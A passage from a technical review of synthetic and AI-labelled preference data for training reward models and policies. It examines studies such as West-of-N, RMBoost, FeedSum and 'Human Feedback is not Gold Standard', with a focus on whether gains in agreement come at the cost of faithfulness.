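The top and bottom lines hold because the base model's estimate is always within ε of the truth. The middle line holds because the method selects the pair with the highest estimate. The proof then assumes that some available pair has a P\* of 1, meaning that one answer is certain to win.

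This assumption is reasonable if N is unlimited, since the policy would eventually write some gibberish that everyone rejects, but less so for 64 summaries from a policy trained to write good ones. For a finite sample, the same argument gives a bound of M − 2ε, where M is the highest P\* of any pair in the sample. If M is 0.85 and ε is 0.05, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.75. If all 64 summaries are about equally good, M is close to 0.5 and the bound is about 0.40, which is below chance.

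The condition on ε is also hard to meet. The original bound is no better than chance once ε reaches 0.25, and a single badly overrated summary can push ε past that point. Choosing the most extreme of many answers makes selecting such a summary more likely. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no decline in performance up to N = 64.

Assuming that every pair has a definite winner, so that P\* is always 0 or 1, does not fix the theorem either. Any ε below 0.5 would then mean that the base model already ranked every pair correctly, so there would be no need to look for extremes.

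Even where the guarantee holds, it covers agreement with human preferences, not factual accuracy. If most readers prefer a summary with a false date, that preference is the correct label under the theorem.

### What West-of-N changed on TL;DR

Pace and colleagues compared several ways of adding synthetic pairs to half of the human-labelled TL;DR data. They measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels. They also used each model to pick the best of 64 summaries, then used a separate model trained on held-out human preferences to compare that summary with a single one from the starting policy.

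| Training pairs | Accuracy on human labels | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With two sampled answers, labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With the best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With the best answer and the worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-training, which labels two ordinary samples, slightly lowered both accuracy and the win rate. Pace and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels on close pairs. West-of-N raised accuracy by 1.6 points and the win rate by 5.2. For comparison, they cite earlier work in which doubling the human data raised accuracy by about 1 point.

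The base model that judged the tournament already scored 72.5 percent on the same task, matching the improved reward model. The base model read two answers together, whereas the reward model has to score each answer on its own. West-of-N may therefore have helped the reward model catch up with the base model at predicting human preferences, but not surpass it.

That is still useful, because reinforcement learning needs a score for a single answer. But the process adds no new human judgement, so the new pairs are unlikely to correct for factual errors that the original labellers missed.

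Pace and colleagues also repeated the process, sampling new answers from the policy after each round of reinforcement learning. Repeating it reduced the gain in accuracy on held-out human labels but improved the best-of-N summaries. The held-out pairs contain answers from other models, so they are a poor test of how well the reward model ranks answers from its own policy. A developer who tracked only held-out accuracy might stop too early. However, the win rates for the summaries came from a model trained on human preferences, which could make the same errors as the reward model.

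West-of-N also improved reward models that started from AI-labeled pairs, and this fully synthetic version performed about as well as one that started from human labels. The gains were generally larger when the base model was more accurate.

### Editing one answer to be better or worse

In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) choose the preference label before the second answer exists. They have a language model write one answer and then tell it to write a better or worse version. The instructions list the qualities it may change. For questions about a set of Wikipedia passages, these are relevance and coherence, factuality and faithfulness, and completeness. An AI judge can then discard any pair whose intended label it disagrees with.

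Shen and colleagues explain the advantage as a balance between label noise and distribution shift. Label noise means wrong labels, and distribution shift means that the synthetic answers differ from those the reward model will later have to score. They describe both with one ratio, written here as w:

```
w = probability of a labelled pair in the synthetic data
    / its probability in human-labelled data
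```

Ideally, w would be 1 for every pair. Suppose 98 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and an AI judge reverses the human choice 10 percent of the time. The judge then picks B with probability 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.116. People pick B with probability 0.02, so w is 5.8. The reward model is therefore trained on the wrong label almost six times as often as it would be with human labels.

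With RLCD and RMBoost the problem is distribution shift. RLCD writes both answers under unusual instructions, so both differ from ordinary ones. RMBoost leaves the first answer as it is and changes only the second:

```
w = P(second answer | prompt, first answer, label, instructions)
    / P(second answer | prompt)
```

When Shen and colleagues estimated w from their data, the median was closer to 1 for RMBoost than for RLCD.

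This formula leaves out the possibility that the edit fails. Shen and colleagues remove the label probabilities on the grounds that swapping the two answers and reversing the label makes both labels equally common. But that only balances the labels across the whole dataset. For any particular pair, one label is still more likely to be right.

The paper's own quality check suggests that the omission matters. The AI judge rejected about 25 percent of RMBoost's pairs but less than 5 percent of RLCD's. Some of the rejections may be the judge's mistakes, but the figures don't suggest that RMBoost's labels are cleaner than RLCD's.

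### RMBoost's accuracy by dataset and reward model

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on the original pairs, on RMBoost pairs written by PaLM 2-L, and on a mixture of the two. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the original dataset.

| Test set | Reward model | Original pairs | RMBoost pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | Gemini Nano-1 | 63.7% | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| QA Feedback | Gemini Nano-2 | 67.6% | 60.6% | 68.4% |
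| QA Feedback | PaLM 2-XXS | 70.3% | 64.1% | 75.0% |
| TL;DR | Gemini Nano-1 | 74.6% | 71.5% | 77.3% |
| TL;DR | Gemini Nano-2 | 80.5% | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| TL;DR | PaLM 2-XXS | 71.5% | 66.8% | 72.7% |
| TL;DR | Gemma 2B | 70.7% | 65.7% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Gemini Nano-1 | 79.7% | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Gemini Nano-2 | 93.0% | 79.3% | 94.1% |
| UltraFeedback | PaLM 2-XXS | 90.6% | 78.1% | 93.8% |
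| UltraFeedback | Gemma 2B | 86.3% | 68.7% | 87.9% |

In every row, RMBoost pairs alone gave lower accuracy than the original pairs, and the mixture gave the highest. Gemma 2B also did better on QA Feedback with the mixture (61.5 percent) than with RMBoost pairs alone (56.9 percent).

The largest gain, more than 10 points, was on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, although Shen and colleagues describe them as human. On the two datasets with human labels, the mixture added 0.8 to 4.7 points.

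Some of these differences may be due to chance. The accuracies in the table for the Gemini and PaLM models are all multiples of 1/256, to within rounding. This suggests that the team tested these models on only 256 pairs, although the test sets contain between 1,272 and 83,629. With 256 pairs, an accuracy of 70 percent has a margin of error of almost 6 points. RMBoost's lead over RLCD in the mixtures was below 5 points in all twelve cases and below 1 point in seven of them.

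The other methods did worse in the same experiment. Adding RLAIF pairs to the original ones lowered accuracy in all eleven combinations in the table. Lee and colleagues measured how much people liked the trained policies, while this experiment measured how often a reward model matched held-out labels, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N improved reward models more than RLCD did, but Shen and colleagues found the reverse in nearly every mixture. Neither ranking is reliable, because each team's method came first in that team's tests.

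The list of named qualities seems to matter for RMBoost. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with a general request for a good or bad answer, Gemini Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback dropped from 68.0 to 63.7 percent, the same as its score without any synthetic pairs. The proportion of synthetic pairs matters too. The successful mixtures were 30 to 50 percent synthetic, and in a pilot study a mixture with seven synthetic pairs for every original one could make the reward model worse.

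### Learning a reward from demonstrations or embeddings

A developer may have good answers but no preference pairs at all. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, train a reward model from such demonstrations alone, using inverse reinforcement learning. This technique looks for a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Training alternates between two steps:

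- Update the policy so that its answers score higher under the current reward model, with the usual KL penalty.
- Update the reward model to widen the gap between the average score of the demonstrations and the average score of the policy's answers.

The demonstrations act as chosen answers and the policy's answers as rejected ones, although nobody has compared them. Zeng and colleagues tested the method with a one-billion-parameter model on TL;DR and a seven-billion-parameter model on UltraChat, a collection of conversations between language models. They report that the learned reward could rank held-out preference pairs. ChatGPT also preferred the resulting policies' answers to those of models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

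The method assumes that everything in the demonstrations is worth imitating. Someone who summarises their own Reddit post may add a detail that the post leaves out. A reward model trained on many such summaries could learn to score unsupported details highly.

Synthetic pairs can also be made of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text, instead of text itself. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) start from the embeddings of existing answers. A small network compresses each embedding, random noise changes it slightly, and the network expands it into a new embedding that keeps the original answer's label.

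Tao and colleagues report that their method produces pairs 18 times faster than generating text and trains better reward models. In theory, the new pairs are guaranteed to approximately preserve the original order of preference, so a mistaken human label would carry over to them. The new pairs contain no text, so nobody could find the mistake by reading them and comparing them with a source.

### What the same budget buys

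*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic pairs at equal cost by using them to train policies with DPO. An eight-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations and Reddit posts, along with two answers to each. Qwen-3-32B then judged every pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label.

The team estimated that a human pair cost $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid its annotators. A synthetic pair cost about 1 cent for helpful dialogue and 2 cents for summaries, so $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic dialogue pairs. Nearly all of the synthetic cost came from the 32 verdicts on each pair. With only one verdict, a dialogue pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent.

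The team trained three base models with seven or eight billion parameters each, then used an AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, to choose between their answers and reference answers from the test set. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic pairs came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen and fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent for Olmo.

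Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the plateau comes from relying on one small generator and one judge, so that further examples add little new information. As Olmo's win rate fell, the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 percent.

Policies trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets for helpfulness, performed about as well as the untrained models when the data cost $1,000 or less. With 10,000 human pairs, which cost $13,000, they beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo.

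On summaries, human pairs did not match synthetic pairs at any number tested. Llama's best win rate was 72 percent with synthetic pairs and 59 percent with human ones. Qwen's win rate fell from 41 percent without training to 20 percent with 230 human pairs, and reached 53 percent only with 12,000.

Price does not fully explain the difference on summaries. Qwen's win rate was lower with 12,000 human pairs than with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 synthetic pairs, which cost a few hundred dollars. The two datasets differ in more than their labels. The human-labelled TL;DR pairs contain summaries that models wrote in 2020 or earlier, and the policies learned to imitate the chosen summaries before DPO began.

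The judge's instructions may also have helped the policies trained on synthetic pairs, by favouring short summaries. Those policies' summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for policies trained on human pairs. Banerjee and colleagues take this as evidence that a bias towards long answers did not produce the result. But they told the summary judge to treat conciseness and correct format as requirements, and to consider other qualities only if both summaries met them.

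Human labels also varied in usefulness. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the "preferred" answer is the Reddit comment with more votes. Training on this dataset made all three models worse. Votes also reflect humour and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers.

### Why mixing failed here

Banerjee and colleagues also divided a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic pairs, spending 95 to 99 percent of it on human ones. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52 to 56 percent with every mixture, lower than with either source alone.

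By contrast, mixing pairs from RMBoost or West-of-N with human pairs improved reward models. The proportion of synthetic pairs explains only part of the conflict between these results. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that spending 5 percent of the budget on them produced almost seven synthetic dialogue pairs for every human one, about the ratio that could harm Shen and colleagues' reward model. But spending 1 percent produced a nearly even mixture, which did not help either.

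The origin of the prompts may matter more. West-of-N and RMBoost added new answers to prompts from the same dataset as the human pairs. Banerjee and colleagues combined two collections with different prompts and answer styles, and a DPO policy has to learn to write in both styles. No experiment has yet separated the effect of prompt origin from the effect of training a policy rather than a reward model.

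### How well the judge matched people

Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team labelled 50 comparisons for each task to check the judge used to calculate the win rates. The table gives the rate of agreement, followed by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Who agreed | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
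| First annotator and judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second annotator and judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This is weak reassurance for summaries, because the annotators agreed on 60 percent of only 50 comparisons. The 95 percent interval for that agreement runs from about 46 to 74 percent, so they may have agreed no more often than chance.

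The check also covers only gpt-oss-20b, which judged the finished policies. For Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training pairs, the team reports self-consistency. On average, 92 percent of its verdicts on a dialogue pair and 88 percent on a pair of summaries matched the majority verdict for that pair. High consistency doesn't show that the labels are right, because a judge that always chose the summary with more invented detail would also be perfectly consistent.

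### Which studies measured faithfulness

Pace and colleagues report win rates and accuracy on human preferences, but no separate score for faithfulness, even in their appendices. Factual errors could still affect the win rates, since the examples they showed to GPT-4, which served as a second judge, include a summary that loses because of a major factual error.

Lee and colleagues scored harmlessness separately, but their win rates for summaries combine all qualities. They also compared the two policies' summaries qualitatively, including for hallucination.

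Shen and colleagues' study comes closest to reporting a separate factual score among the studies of pair construction. In an appendix, they report that RMBoost raised UltraFeedback's "honesty" rating by 1.67 and its "verbalized calibration" rating by 0.12, but they don't give the scale. Neither rating involves checking an answer against a source. They could have measured faithfulness on QA Feedback, where every question comes with Wikipedia passages and faithfulness is one of the qualities RMBoost edits, but they report only overall accuracy for that dataset.

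Banerjee and colleagues did not report faithfulness separately either, although they instructed their summary judge to list each summary's claims and mark the unsupported ones. The judge output a ranking, a short justification and a note of any format violation, but no count of unsupported claims.

The only pair of synthetic summaries printed in the paper shows that the chosen summary can contain an error. In the post, an employee accuses their company of exaggerating its environmental record, but says that its products meet regulatory requirements. The chosen summary says that the post hints at "departmental compliance issues", which the post never mentions. The rejected summary also adds an unsupported detail by calling the employee an executive, but it doesn't invent a compliance problem.

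## Does faithfulness improve along with agreement?

Faithfulness sometimes improves along with agreement. When a capable AI judge checks every sentence against the source, training on its labels can make summaries more faithful and better in other ways. With a weaker judge or a different training method, other qualities have improved while faithfulness fell. Factual accuracy can also fall after training on human labels, so a drop after training on synthetic pairs doesn't show that the synthetic labels caused it.

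### Human and AI labels on the same summaries

After comparing human and AI labels on the same Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues read summaries written by the policies trained with each. They noticed that the policy trained with human labels sometimes invented a plausible detail where the other did not. For example, one of its summaries gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. The policy trained with AI labels instead sometimes wrote run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post hadn't asked that.

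To check whether these were isolated cases, the team had annotators rank the two policies' summaries on 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, without knowing which policy wrote each summary. The difference in scores was not statistically significant.

A sample of 70 can only reveal a large difference. If each example counted as a win for one policy or the other, a policy would have needed 44 wins, or 63 percent, to reach significance. If one policy invented something in 20 percent of its summaries and the other in 10 percent, a comparison of 70 summaries from each would miss the difference more than half the time.

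The AI judge picked the same summary as the human annotators on 78 percent of the pairs where the annotators had been confident. The experiment dates from 2023 and used small policies, so it is weak evidence about how current judges compare with people.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) covers more datasets, but with less control, since they differ in more than their labels. It compares versions of the 13-billion-parameter model TÜLU 2, each trained with DPO on one of 14 preference datasets. Synthetic datasets generally gave better results than human-annotated ones, especially on truthfulness. On a separate measure of factual knowledge, all the versions scored within one point of each other. Both measures concern factuality, not faithfulness to a source.

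### How FeedSum scores a summary

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, measured faithfulness separately from other qualities. Their dataset, FeedSum, contains AI feedback on 125,000 summaries that 13 models wrote of news articles, medical papers, meetings and other documents. In its most detailed form, the feedback comes from Llama 3 70B, which gives each summary three scores:

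- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that are correct according to the document.
- Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes.
- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

A language model extracts the key facts from a summary that a person wrote of the same document.

In one example, GPT-4 Turbo summarised a radio report on a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president. All three sentences of the summary were faithful and relevant, and they covered three of the five key facts, so it scored 100, 60 and 100 percent, an average of 87. A Mistral model's summary scored 25, 60 and 50 percent, an average of 45. The two summaries formed a preference pair because a chosen summary must average at least 80 and a rejected one must score at least 20 points lower.

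Like any overall label, the average can favour the less faithful summary. A summary with 60 percent of its sentences faithful and scores of 90 and 100 percent on the other two measures averages 83 percent. It would be chosen over a completely faithful summary that scores 40 percent on both other measures, which averages 60 percent.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on 92,000 pairs, then had Llama 3 70B score the trained model's summaries of 1,400 new documents. They didn't ask anyone for an overall preference among the summaries, so completeness and conciseness have to serve as proxies for what readers like.

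### Training on one quality at a time

The team also trained separate policies on pairs selected by a single score. The last row of the table shows the result of averaging the three scores before selecting the pairs.

| Score used to select the pairs | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
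| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training for completeness lowered faithfulness by 1.8 points, possibly because a policy trained to include more facts has more chances to get one wrong. Training for conciseness lowered completeness by 9 points but slightly raised faithfulness.

Training for faithfulness hardly harmed the other two qualities. Completeness fell by only 0.6 points, so leaving out difficult material probably explains little of the increase in the share of faithful sentences.

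Selecting pairs by the average improved all three scores. Compared with training for faithfulness alone, faithfulness was about 1 point lower and completeness was almost 4 points higher. Averaging the weights of the three separately trained policies instead gave lower scores on all three qualities, with faithfulness at 90.2 percent.

The combined gains were 6.7 percentage points for faithfulness, 3.1 for completeness and 20.9 for conciseness. However, faithfulness started much closer to 100 percent, and it improved the most relative to its remaining gap. Training cut the share of unfaithful sentences by about half, from 13.6 to 6.9 percent. It closed 38 percent of the gap to 100 percent for conciseness and only 7 percent for completeness.

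Faithfulness reached 93.7 percent with 23,000 pairs and was no higher with 92,000, while conciseness rose from 61.1 to 65.9 percent. A developer who kept adding pairs because the average was still rising would have gotten shorter, more relevant summaries, but not more faithful ones.

These documents are also fairly ordinary, so the gains may not carry over to sources that contradict what the model has learned.

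### What a weaker judge changes

Song and colleagues created four sets of labels for the same pool of summaries. For the first two, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B each labeled one set, using the same prompt to give every summary one overall grade from 1 to 5. For the third, the 70B model graded faithfulness, completeness and conciseness separately. The fourth used the sentence-level scores described above. Each set supplied 92,000 pairs for DPO.

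The next table shows the faithfulness of the resulting policies according to three evaluators. The last column averages the human evaluation scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.

| Training labels | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o | People | People, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.2% | 77.4% |
| Small judge, overall grade | 83.6% | 84.3% | 86.8% | 78.7% |
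| Large judge, overall grade | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Large judge, three grades | 88.9% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 81.9% |
| Large judge, sentence by sentence | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

With the small judge's labels, human ratings of faithfulness fell by 3.4 points, while completeness rose by 3.3 and conciseness by 4.2. The average rose, which hides this trade-off. With the large judge's overall grades, all three qualities improved.

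The human evaluation covered only 70 documents per policy, so chance could account for a loss of 3.4 points. But both automated evaluations also showed a loss, on 1,400 documents. When the team repeated the experiment with Gemma 2B as the policy, faithfulness again fell with the small judge's labels, from 55.8 to 50.7 percent, while completeness and conciseness rose.

Both judges produced synthetic labels from the same prompt, so the labels being synthetic can't explain the difference between them. The small judge's grades also matched human ratings less well, with a rank correlation of 0.36, against 0.47 for the large judge's overall grades and 0.65 for its sentence-level scores. Song and colleagues report that the small judge gave most summaries a 3 or a 4, so poor summaries were often chosen.

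The large judge's overall grades had a different weakness. In the pairs built from them, 74 percent of the rejected summaries came from three older, smaller summarisers, so these pairs may mainly teach the policy to write like a newer model. In the pairs built from sentence-level scores, those summarisers supplied 31 percent of the rejected summaries and 19 percent of the chosen ones.

Llama 3 70B both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, which could exaggerate the gain from its own labels. When GPT-4o scored the results, sentence-level labels raised faithfulness by 3.7 points, a little over half the gain under Llama 3 70B's scoring. When people scored them, the gain was 7.8 points. Faithfulness rose under all three sets of scores, so it is fairly certain that sentence-level labels improve it, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

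### Human labels and planted errors

Song and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on about 1,000 pairs from UniSumEval, a dataset in which people rated summaries for the same three qualities. Faithfulness rose by 1.0 point, to 87.4 percent. With 5,000 pairs from FeedSum, it reached 91.3 percent.

This is not a fair comparison of human and AI labels, because the FeedSum set was five times as large and the judge that labelled it also scored the results. The UniSumEval ratings cost more than $30,000 for 2,025 summaries, which illustrates why developers use AI judges.

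Another 5,000 pairs came from SynFac-Edit, a clinical summary collection in which a language model had edited good summaries to make them worse. Although these pairs concern faithfulness specifically, training on them lowered faithfulness from 86.4 to 78.9 percent. Completeness also fell, while conciseness rose by 11 points. Song and colleagues attribute the loss to the collection's small size and clinical subject matter. Size alone doesn't explain the loss, because the same number of FeedSum pairs produced a gain.

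How the errors got into the summaries may also matter. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports that when DPO used deliberately added hallucinations, faithfulness was highest with pairs that contained both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions. It was lower when the data contained much more hallucinated text. As with RLCD's pairs, the model may learn to avoid deliberate flaws but not natural ones. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead changes how preference training treats factual errors.

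### The same labels with a reward model

The FeedSum results described so far come from DPO. Song and colleagues also used the sentence-level pairs to train an explicit reward model based on Llama 3 8B, then trained a policy against it with PPO. Another experiment used KTO, which learns from individual answers marked as good or bad instead of from pairs.

| Training method | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
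|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| Reward model and PPO | 84.2% | 55.8% | 42.6% |
| KTO | 80.9% | 59.3% | 78.8% |

Training with the reward model and PPO made the summaries worse on every score, so the result is not a trade-off. Song and colleagues suspect that the reward model was too inaccurate. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with Llama 3 70B's evaluations, which they considered too low. PPO may instead have been badly tuned, since they ran it for 30,000 steps, five times as many as DPO. Testing the reward model on pairs that differed only in faithfulness would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they didn't do this.

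KTO did produce a trade-off, raising conciseness by almost 34 points and lowering faithfulness by 5.5. Its average across the three scores was 73.0 percent, almost the same as DPO's 73.5, even though the share of unfaithful sentences in its summaries was nearly three times as large. The same AI feedback can therefore help or harm faithfulness, depending on how the policy learns from it.

### Removing the reward for faithfulness

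Another experiment changed what the reward measured. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, built SynPro, a system that rewrites web documents so that a new language model can learn more from them. A model with one billion parameters does the rewriting. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise a sum of three scores:

```
reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 · usefulness
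```

A small language model grades the quality of the writing, including its coherence. The usefulness score estimates how much the text would help the new model at its current stage of training. Neither score compares the rewritten text with the original document, so neither measures whether a fact came from the original. For rephrasing tasks, the faithfulness score is 1 if the new version is close enough in meaning, keeps the structure and is at most 25 percent longer, and 0 otherwise.

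Yu and Xiong tested the rewriting model on 1,000 documents not seen during reinforcement learning. They measured how similar the rewrites were to the originals with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to match the words of one text to the most similar words in another.

| Rewriting model | Rephrasing: mean BERTScore | Reformatting: faithful outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.68 | 34.8% |
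| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| Trained with the faithfulness reward | 0.75 | 96.1% |

For rephrasing, training without the faithfulness reward left the text further from its source than no training. BERTScore is only an approximate measure of faithfulness, because changing one date in a long document would hardly affect it. BERTScore was also part of the reward, so some improvement was to be expected. However, the model trained with the faithfulness reward also did better on a similarity measure that was not part of the reward.

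Reformatting turns a document into another form, such as questions and answers. On this task, the share of faithful outputs rose even without the faithfulness reward. The untrained model gave an incorrect or unsupported answer 57 percent of the time, so a general improvement in quality may have removed some of these errors. The judge that measured faithfulness also supplied the reward for it, which may inflate the 96.1 percent figure. In an independent check, 76 percent of the trained model's outputs preserved at least 80 percent of the names in the source, compared with 62 percent for the untrained model.

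The experiment shows that improving a text's quality can move it away from its source when the training reward doesn't refer to the source. It doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic labels, because models supplied the scores whether or not the reward included faithfulness, and there were no preference pairs and no version with human judgements. An AI judge of summaries usually does read the source, so its labels contain at least some information about faithfulness.

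### A loss after training on human labels

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found that factual accuracy fell after training on preferences labelled by people rather than AI. They used about 100,000 pairs of model-written answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset to train three Pythia models and Llama 7B. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the answers people had chosen, then trained it further with either DPO or PPO. The reward model used for PPO ranked 69 percent of held-out pairs correctly.

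Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, used to measure factuality, fell by an average of 25 percent across the four models and both methods. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the loss.

The 25 percent is probably a relative change. Li and colleagues report a 31 percent improvement in recognising immoral actions, and that figure is relative, since the error rate fell from 56.8 to about 39 percent. If so, an accuracy of 40 percent would have fallen to 30, not 15. Random guessing would score 20 to 25 percent, since each question had four or five options.

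Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen answers, without comparing them with the rejected ones. A researcher who tested the models only at the beginning and end would have blamed DPO or PPO for a loss that mostly happened earlier.

Song and colleagues saw something similar in summaries. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on human-written summaries, without preference pairs, faithfulness fell from 86.4 to 77.4 percent and conciseness rose from 45.0 to 66.6 percent.

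Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes. For the largest Pythia model, a small number of examples accounted for most of the estimated effect of fine-tuning on truthfulness. Removing them might prevent some of the drop in truthfulness, but the team did not retrain the model to test this.

Training on human labels doesn't always make a model less truthful, since most versions of InstructGPT became more truthful. To attribute a loss of truthfulness to synthetic labels, a study would need to measure truthfulness after supervised fine-tuning and include a matched version trained on human labels.

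### Trade-offs, uneven gains and other results

The table below lists the results relevant to both agreement and faithfulness. The changes for the two DPO experiments with FeedSum labels come from human ratings. The other changes for Song and colleagues come from Llama 3 70B's scores, and all of them are in percentage points.

The trade-offs all come from experiments with AI-labelled or AI-edited data, none of which had a matched version with human labels. These experiments also used DPO or KTO, without an explicit reward model. Every row describes a trained policy's outputs, so none shows how often a reward model ranks a faithful summary above an unfaithful one.

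| Study | Label source | Training | Change in preference, or nearest measure | Change in faithfulness or factuality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | AI compared with people, same pairs | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Each policy won half of the comparisons | No significant difference on 70 examples | Neither |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | AI, people and web data, different pairs | DPO | Instruction following improved | Truthfulness improved; factual knowledge barely changed | Neither, since preference was not measured |
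| Song and colleagues | Large AI judge, sentence by sentence | DPO | Completeness +6.1, conciseness +17.5 | Faithfulness +7.8 | Uneven gain |
| Song and colleagues | Small AI judge, overall grade | DPO | Completeness +3.3, conciseness +4.2 | Faithfulness −3.4 | Trade-off |
| Song and colleagues | People, about 1,000 pairs | DPO | Completeness +3.5, conciseness +5.6 | Faithfulness +1.0 | Uneven gain |
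| Song and colleagues | AI edits of clinical summaries | DPO | Completeness −6.3, conciseness +11.3 | Faithfulness −7.5 | Trade-off with conciseness only |
| Song and colleagues | Large AI judge, sentence by sentence | Reward model and PPO | Completeness −2.5, conciseness −2.4 | Faithfulness −2.2 | Neither, since everything fell |
| Song and colleagues | Large AI judge, sentence by sentence | KTO | Completeness +1.0, conciseness +33.8 | Faithfulness −5.5 | Trade-off |
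| Yu and Xiong | No preference labels | Reinforcement learning without a faithfulness reward | Not measured | Similarity to source fell in rephrasing; faithfulness rose in reformatting | Neither |
| Li and colleagues | People | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO or DPO | Not measured | TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 25 percent | Neither |
| Amatya and colleagues | The model's own judgements | DPO | Won about 74 percent of comparisons with the earlier version | Factual precision fell from 53.9 to 51.6 | Trade-off |
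| Ouyang and colleagues | People | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Won 85 percent of comparisons with GPT-3 | Rate of invented content fell from 41 to 21 percent | Neither, since both improved on scales that can't be compared |

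## Do preference labels undercount factual errors?

Some of the losses in faithfulness could begin before training, if the preference labels give too little weight to factual accuracy, as human labels do. People mark an answer down when they notice a false statement, but less than for some other faults, and they miss most false statements, especially in confident prose. AI judges can do better or worse than people, depending on what information they have and how closely they check it.

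### What lowers an overall rating

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group checked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", which means misrepresenting the material in the request and so corresponds to unfaithfulness. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

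The team then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. Ratings like these push a reward model to penalize refusals more than false statements, which is a problem when the honest answer is "I don't know".

Asking about facts separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a text is irrelevant but no less true. The instructions said to judge factuality regardless of the request, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the misplaced texts. A bad general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

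The regression also covers only the errors that crowdworkers marked. It can't show the effect of errors that they missed.

### Confident wording hides errors

To find out how many errors crowdworkers miss, Hosking and colleagues had models write 1,500 more texts, some under an extra instruction about tone. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. The crowdworkers didn't see these instructions and were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

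The three authors checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Instruction about tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
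| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers reported was real, they caught at most about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary texts, 57 percent in cautious texts, and 9 percent in authoritative texts. They reported the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts, where the authors found the most.

Complex vocabulary didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual errors in simple texts (5.1 percent) and complex texts (4.4 percent), and the authors found fewer errors in the complex texts than in the simple ones.

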